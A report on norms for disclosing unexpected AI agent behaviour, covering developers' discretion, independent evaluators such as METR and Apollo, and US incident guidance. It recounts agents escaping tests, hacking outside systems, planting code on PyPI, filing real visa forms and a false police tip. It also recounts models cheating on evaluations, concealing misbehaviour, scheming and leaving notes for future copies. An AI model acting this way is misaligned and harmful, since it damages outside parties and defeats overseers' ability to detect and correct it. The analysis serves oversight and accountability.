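# Reporting unexpected AI behaviour: developers' norms, independent evaluators and incident-reporting rules

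## Unexpected AI behaviour and the organisations that report it

Companies that train AI models sometimes find that a model has done something nobody asked it to do. It may have reached the open internet from a closed test, misled the person using it, or worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is usually the first to know and often the only one, so it must decide whom to tell, how soon and in what detail. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 such disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. By his own tally, the true number of events was above 80.

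In one of the smaller cases, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. According to the summary in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic published this on 9 October 2026 without naming the agency. According to a State Department spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic's agents had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, and the department processed none of them because all were incomplete.

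The accounts differ on when the model filed the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that the model filed them "across May and August", which suggests a single year. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, gives only the months. Anthropic told the department on 8 October 2026, either about two months or about fourteen months after most of the forms were filed.

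No one has identified any damage from the forms, but they prompted the US government to act. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported on 9 October that the White House wanted such events reported, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the demand to the visa case. The demand was the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. The Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It called the process "not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it. Within a week it had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting procedure.

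### Behaviour, near miss, incident

The model in the visa case was working as an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word for AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting with the world on their own, such as by browsing websites, running code or buying things. An agent consists of a model and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools such as a browser and returns the results. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems so that mistakes stay inside it. Other tests need the real internet, because developers also want to see how an agent handles real websites.

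Each run leaves a transcript of what the agent did. The transcript sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Investigators value this text because it can show why an agent acted. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite the finding that developers who heavily penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can end up with a model that hides it. A chain of thought that shows no misconduct is therefore weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

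Unexpected behaviour, the broadest of these terms, is any action by an AI system that its developer or user did not intend and would not have approved, whether or not it caused harm. An AI incident is an event in which the system's behaviour caused harm or breached a boundary. The visa applications were an incident because the model went outside a practice exercise and sent forms to a live government service. If a network filter had blocked the forms, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

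Official definitions draw the lines differently, and each law that requires reports has its own. In the United States the nearest thing to a standard is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. They write of "super intelligence" (SI) where others write of AI because an executive order tells federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. Their "SI control incident" has three elements:

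- one or more agents take significant actions;
- neither the operator nor an attacker instructed those actions;
- the actions compromise limits that the operator set, openly or by implication, to define the task or to keep humans in control.

Harm to an outsider is not among them. An agent that follows malicious instructions planted in a web page (a prompt injection) falls outside the definition because an attacker directed it. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, though one event can be both. They define a near miss as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

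Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a control incident. The word "significant" leaves some room for doubt, since the agencies have left severity scoring to future work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a stricter definition of an incident. The definition, which Ezell and colleagues reproduce, requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards". Under this definition, twenty incomplete forms that no official processed would be a hazard at most.

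A misalignment incident is one in which the system knowingly acted against the intentions of its developer or user, so nobody can identify one from the system's actions alone. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it mistakenly expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content for its task and did not intend to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

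A stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, did something more serious in a cybersecurity test. It went to great lengths to plant malicious code on PyPI, the online library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic called this misalignment, even though the model had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Anthropic was therefore judging its own model, and its verdict depended on comparing what the model wrote with what it did. It is unclear from press accounts what the research model in the visa case believed the live form to be.

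### Who can see what, and who pays

Developers, which are funded by investors and customers, hold nearly all the evidence: the models, the training records and the full set of transcripts. They have not necessarily read it. Anthropic's first search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins at outside organisations. It missed a separate batch containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found that batch in August while compiling material for an outside evaluator, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

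The outside evaluator was METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI agents can do. Like Apollo Research and Redwood Research, METR is an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both the developers and government that tests models or reviews developers' safety claims. METR and Redwood rely mainly on philanthropic donations. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Apollo, which began in London, has combined grants with paid work for developers. An evaluator's access depends on what the developer agrees to, and ranges from the finished model alone to internal transcripts and interviews with staff.

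Commercial testing contractors work directly for the developer. Irregular, a security company with venture-capital backing, sells tests of models' hacking skills and sees the runs it conducts or hosts. Contractors can also be involved in an incident, in which case both they and the developer paying them have their own conduct to account for. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic blamed the July break-ins on a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

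The government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart inside NIST, are taxpayer-funded and test models that developers give them. They see everything in their own tests but little of what happens in developers' tests. Their own tests can be enough to reveal unexpected behaviour. In August 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

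The affected organisations pay for their own security and have only their own logs to rely on, which may not alert them to a problem. Of the three organisations in the July cases, Anthropic had reached two when it published, and neither had noticed anything. Philadelphia's spam filter had caught the false murder tip, so no investigator saw it and no one had reason to ask where it came from. The Mitiga executive complains that the federal guidance addresses the companies running the agents and offers the affected organisations nothing. He has a commercial interest, since he sells security to such organisations, but the guidance does name developers and testers as its main audience.

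Public incident databases have the least access to the evidence. Governments pay for the OECD's monitor, while non-profit groups run others, such as the AI Incident Database, on grants and donations. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases draw mostly on public material, so they usually lack the chain of thought and other sensitive records that would explain an event. Automation also introduces errors. One machine-written OECD entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic breaking into outside companies but classifies the event as a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The software seems to have classified a news article about regulation rather than the break-ins behind it. Such errors carry over into any incident count based on the database.

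Employees may see as much as the company does, but they have a financial stake in it because it pays them, often partly in shares.

### How a behaviour becomes known

Developers most regularly report unexpected behaviour in the system card, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and observed behaviour. Anthropic had described milder forms of Mythos 5's conduct in earlier cards. But a card accompanies a release, so a research model that is never released, as may happen with the one in the visa case, need not have one. Developers report single events in incident posts. For its first of 2026, Anthropic opened its review on 23 July, identified the three break-ins the next day, told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published the post on 30 July.

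An evaluator's report gives an outsider's account of an incident in addition to the developer's. METR published such a report in August, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Notifying the affected party is a separate step, which developers have handled unevenly. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI waited a month after learning that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Once an affected organisation knows about an incident, it can publicise it independently. After hearing from Anthropic on 7 October, Philadelphia's police issued a press release about the false tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

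A developer can also report to a government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal notification to a designated authority from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The American guidance of October recommends both. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it advises companies to meet any legal duties they have and to volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. It also advises them to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

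Some behaviour becomes public through people the developer did not choose to tell. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. An employee can also become a whistleblower by going to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblowing is the most demanding route for the person who takes it, and it matters most when the company has decided to say nothing.

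Most of the other routes begin with a decision inside the company. Fischer and Presta observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that no US federal law clearly requires them to report such breakouts. There are four competing views on whether to keep this arrangement or what should replace it. Defenders of developers' discretion hold that the company should decide what to disclose because it understands its systems and bears the risk of exposing secrets. Supporters of confidential access want developers to open their records to outside evaluators under agreements that govern what the evaluators may see and publish. Others argue that an evaluator's findings deserve trust only if the evaluator can publish them without the developer's approval. Advocates of a legal duty want statutes that require developers to report defined events to a government body by a fixed deadline.

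## The case for letting developers decide what to disclose

Defenders of developers' discretion expect companies to disclose, but they want the company to choose when, to whom and in how much technical detail. The US government took a similar position in the autumn of 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

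The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published the fullest version of the argument. It made its case in an issue brief of May 2026 and, two days later, in slides for NIST's workshop on incidents. The Forum accepts some legal duties, namely formal reports to government on serious events, provided that the rules define those events precisely. It wants everything else to be reported through voluntary channels. In June, the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

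### What the developer knows and what it must protect

To find out why an agent left its sandbox, an investigator needs the agent's transcript, its chain of thought, the network logs, the tool calls that the system refused, and sometimes copies of the model from several stages of its training. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary of the federal practices of October 2026, includes all of these in the evidence that a developer should preserve. The developer normally holds most of it. Its engineers also built the model, and often the test environment, so they can usually tell a configuration error from a fault in the model sooner than anyone else. This is a good reason to let the developer investigate first, but a weaker reason to let it decide what to publish, because it can show its logs to someone else.

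Incident response also needs to be fast. The Forum describes it as real-time work under uncertainty, led by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A government office that receives a report usually cannot switch the agent off, and the Forum cautions that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond.

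The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume engineers have already found the root cause or measured the full impact. It argues that such deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports or burden companies with demands they cannot meet. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete analysis within days, but a much weaker one to requiring a short first notice that something has happened. Fischer and Presta report that after one of its agents breached the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

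Publishing details can also be dangerous, because a precise account of how an agent broke into a system can serve as instructions for another attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes expert review of all material on AI and cyber threats before publication, because such material can create "information hazards", accurate information that helps someone do harm. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and exchanging information with competitors may raise antitrust problems. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when government agencies might have to publish information that companies had given them voluntarily.

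These are sound reasons for leaving a working exploit or a training method out of a public report. They seldom justify hiding that an incident occurred, and they give a company no obvious reason to keep the incident from the organisation whose system the agent entered.

The argument about timing and categories is that any law written now must define reportable events while the technical agencies are still working out their own definitions. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its core guidance on incident response and may split it into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November that also names information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Even basic terms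 are unsettled. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Amending a statute may take years, far longer than a company needs to change its reporting policy. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting an agency update the definitions, though companies would then have to keep up with the changes.

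The Forum also expects overly broad definitions to generate so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and vague wording to lead each company to interpret its duty differently. It fears that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if telling a competitor about a weakness could trigger a duty to report it to the state. The Forum would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary channels. The drawback is that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, as Hoefer points out, but someone has to collect them in one place to see the pattern.

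### System cards and incident posts

Developers already publish a good deal without a general federal duty to do so, and the capability results in their system cards can be very specific. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Meserole cited in his testimony, includes the model's results on CyBench, a set of tasks that tests whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws by itself. Mythos was the first model to complete every task.

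A card's section on unwanted behaviour covers actions such as deceiving a user or working around a restriction. It can alert readers to a tendency before it causes trouble, as Anthropic's earlier cards could have done for Mythos 5's conduct on PyPI. But the developer chooses most of the tests and decides which examples to print, and readers cannot inspect the runs it left out. A card is also better suited to describing tendencies than to recording events. It may tell readers that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions, but not whose computer the model entered or when.

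Incident posts fill some of that gap. A useful post explains what task the model had, which boundary it crossed, how the company discovered this, whom it notified and what it has changed since. Hoefer says a candid report may state exactly what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. The post needs to give the date of each event separately. In the case of the false police tip, the model sent the message in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October, so a post that gave only the last two dates would make the company look much quicker than it was.

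Developers report incidents in different forms because they aren't bound by a common template. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. Anthropic published a report on break-ins by its own models and assessed their alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developer intends. Both companies went well beyond a bare announcement, but each decided what the public would see.

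Candour also carries a legal risk. Hoefer notes that the details in a report that help engineers prevent the next failure could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. Defenders of discretion can cite this risk as a reason not to require companies to disclose such reports, but it is also a reason to expect that a company left to itself will sometimes write less candid ones.

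### What developers tell one another

Some information is too sensitive for a public post but useful to other developers, and the Forum exists partly to pass it on. Its founders gave it that mandate in July 2023. All its member companies signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes its scope. Members share three kinds of information:

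- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of the attackers and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

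At first, only member companies could take part. Before the agreement, the Forum tried the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The issue brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations, preparing for incidents and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. Each use must serve safety or security, so a member may use a competitor's warning to strengthen its own defences but not to make a more attractive product. The Forum thinks this restriction keeps members sharing information, because the information goes to the people building defences against the risk.

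It is hard to judge from outside how well the agreement works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop resources against biological and cyber misuse. The update doesn't state how many exchanges took place or identify any safeguard that a company changed as a result, so the claim that sharing has made models safer depends on the participants' own account.

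The agreement also fits the events of 2026 poorly. It covers flaws, attackers and capabilities, and most of its examples involve people misusing or attacking a model. If an agent files real visa applications during an exercise, a member could share that as a possible sign of a weakness in "intended functionality" or of a worrying degree of autonomy, but the agreement has no separate category for incidents. The organisations that an agent affects are not parties to the agreement, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The Forum hopes to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

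### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, so two of the Forum's six members are outside the Accord.

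The signatories start from the principle that safety is each company's own job, and that a company should do that job in a way that earns the trust of its customers and the public. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the one-page text, in which they commit their companies to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
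- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The external auditor is the most substantial of the four commitments, since developers currently do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard points out that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method. They promised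 to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

The Accord matters less for the reporting of unexpected behaviour than its prominence suggests. Under it, the internal teams and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four commitments obliges a company to disclose an incident to the public, the government or any organisation its agent has harmed.

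### The federal practices of October 2026

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are more directly relevant. The ten practices are grouped into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and mainly concern agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

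To prepare for incidents, a developer should first limit each agent to the systems and information its task requires, and state those limits clearly in its instructions. The developer should also write its own criteria for how severe an incident is, rehearse its response, and give outsiders a way to report incidents, such as finding an agent in their system. To detect problems, it should keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits.

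After an incident, the developer should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence. National Law Review adds that humans should verify the key facts and that a model from a different family should cross-check them. Before a restart, the developer can replay the incident against its strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it. It should then write an after-action report and record the risk it has decided to accept. If the incident occurred during training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

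The last three practices deal with disclosure. A developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. The agencies want the voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it compromised. Other developers can learn more from such a report than from an ordinary breach notice.

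The practices show that voluntary reporting can be specific about content. The agencies are much looser about timing. Their advice on telling the public, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, lets the company judge what is appropriate and feasible. NIST also convened developers and evaluators of agents in a task group, whose members gave feedback on the practices, ExecutiveGov reports. Their involvement makes the advice more likely to be workable, but it may also make the advice less demanding of them than outsiders would have wished.

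### The objection and the reply

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company chooses when its own failures become known. The people who decide whether to publish an incident are the ones publication would embarrass, and only they know the facts when they decide. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is delaying publication to investigate thoroughly or for the sake of a product launch.

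Defenders reply that companies are less free than this suggests. A developer sells its models to businesses that have to trust it, and a reputation for concealment would drive those businesses away. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes greater confidence among customers and the public as an aim of the Accord, so the signatories evidently value that trust. Investors also put pressure on companies. Anthropic filed papers in October 2026 for a planned public share offering, according to Hoefer's article, and US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks.

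Existing liability is the weakest part of the reply for now. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself it is hard to say who that was. This may change. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. A developer that ignored the practices would then have a harder time in court, even though they are voluntary. But liability can make a company less forthcoming as well as more careful. The same lawyers advise companies to conduct incident investigations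 under their counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve the legal privilege that lets them withhold documents from an opponent.

All of these pressures also depend on someone outside the company learning of the incident. Customers cannot leave over a break-in they don't know about, and an insurer cannot raise the premium for it. A company that discloses promptly may look worse than a competitor that says nothing. Defenders can answer that silence is risky, because an affected organisation, an evaluator, a journalist or an employee may reveal the incident anyway, and the company will then have to explain its silence as well. The strength of that answer depends on how often concealed incidents come out, and on what developers have done when they had reason to think theirs would not.

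## The case for confidential access by agreement

Supporters of confidential access want the developer to show its evidence to an independent evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The evaluator can then study unreleased models, internal documents and full transcripts that no company would publish, and tell the public its conclusions without revealing the confidential material.

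METR (2026) gave an evaluator's view of this arrangement in a note to its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It wants developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential, and it considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a developer's view in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that reviewers with more access understand what is happening more clearly and are better placed to point it out.

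Readers still need a way to tell whether the missing material matters. METR addresses this with a redaction statement, a short public note on whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Evaluators can test a public model without the developer's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, done in early 2025 without the company's involvement. Before release, only the developer can grant access, and the finished product may not be enough, because safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests can also hide what it is able to do. For this reason, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without such safeguards.

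To learn why a model acted as it did, an evaluator needs the raw chain of thought, which developers often hide from ordinary users. The evaluator also needs to know whether training taught the model to hide suspicious reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four large developers told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also concluded, from information about the models' architecture, that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

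An evaluator needs usage data and interviews with staff to learn how many copies of a model a company runs on its own work and what those copies are allowed to access. Neither the model nor its reasoning reveals this. The models may also be unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR informally polled employees about an unreleased model when it studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. On average, those who used the model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's earlier research gives reason to distrust such estimates, but nobody could have collected them without access to Anthropic's staff.

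An evaluator can partly judge whether safeguards work by reading the alerts that a developer's monitoring system raised and checking what staff did about them. But these records contain only what the system caught. To find out what it misses, someone has to try to get past it, and that takes permission to work inside the company. METR's *Updates* page describes two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. A METR researcher attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring, and later one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered weaknesses the companies had not known about.

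The origins of a behaviour are the hardest thing to trace from outside, because they lie in the training data and training runs. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic reports that an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic thought this probably happened because the training data included transcripts it had published from that research. An outside tester would have seen the persona but could only have guessed at the cause.

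After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR listed questions that an outside investigation of such an event should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It admitted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

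### Testing a model before release

In the most familiar kind of engagement, an evaluator tests a model shortly before the developer launches it. Apollo Research did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the final model in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo found the early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), it also tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave notes for later copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

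Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but it was worried by how often the model deceived when deception served its goal. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's response from the same system card. Anthropic said its own staff had observed much the same behaviour. It attributed most, but not all, of this behaviour to a fault not yet corrected in the copy Apollo tested, which too readily obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

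This case is encouraging for supporters of confidential access. Apollo, an outside evaluator, reached a damaging conclusion, and Anthropic published it in its own launch document. But Apollo's advice did not bind Anthropic, and the public read it because Anthropic included it. Other arrangements are possible. In a 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to choose from six, ranging from publication without the company's approval to keeping the findings internal. The options in between included publishing the evaluator's report in full, editing it first, or replacing it with the company's own summary.

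A year later, METR had more information when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but its result was less definite. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and above 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

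METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, but that judgement relied substantially on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, as well as on the general trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own internal use of AI. These incidents and METR's own observations showed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, reasoning that a developer able to catch and report such conduct would probably catch worse. It warned that a later model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to escape detection. METR wrote that testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

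METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

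### Reviewing the developer's own argument

An evaluator can examine the developer's written case that a model is safe instead of testing the model from scratch. METR did this for Anthropic in October 2025, drawing on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

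Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and wording that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

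Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought the follow-up messages might have nudged people towards reassuring replies. It had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

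METR disagreed with the reasoning as well as the data. Anthropic treated the danger as low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the direction.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests had found the model less capable than the feared scenario required, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the section as Anthropic first wrote it and one that allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

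METR's review is good evidence for the confidential approach. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had shared the details of its survey, and the public learned of it because Anthropic let METR publish. Anthropic had a right to redact sensitive material, which it did not use, and a general right to veto the review. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed it, people could at least have noticed that it never appeared. METR wanted later agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

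The review was slow, however. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months. A review this slow comes too late to affect the release, though it can improve the developer's next argument.

METR has since used the same method to review the corresponding section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, using a private version and other internal data, and its verdict was less favourable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

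### Assessing whole companies: the Frontier Risk Report

Both kinds of engagement focus on particular models, usually around their release. But a company may use its strongest agents for its own work for months before releasing them, or never release them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed whole companies instead of particular models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which described their internal agents as they were between 16 February and 16 March.

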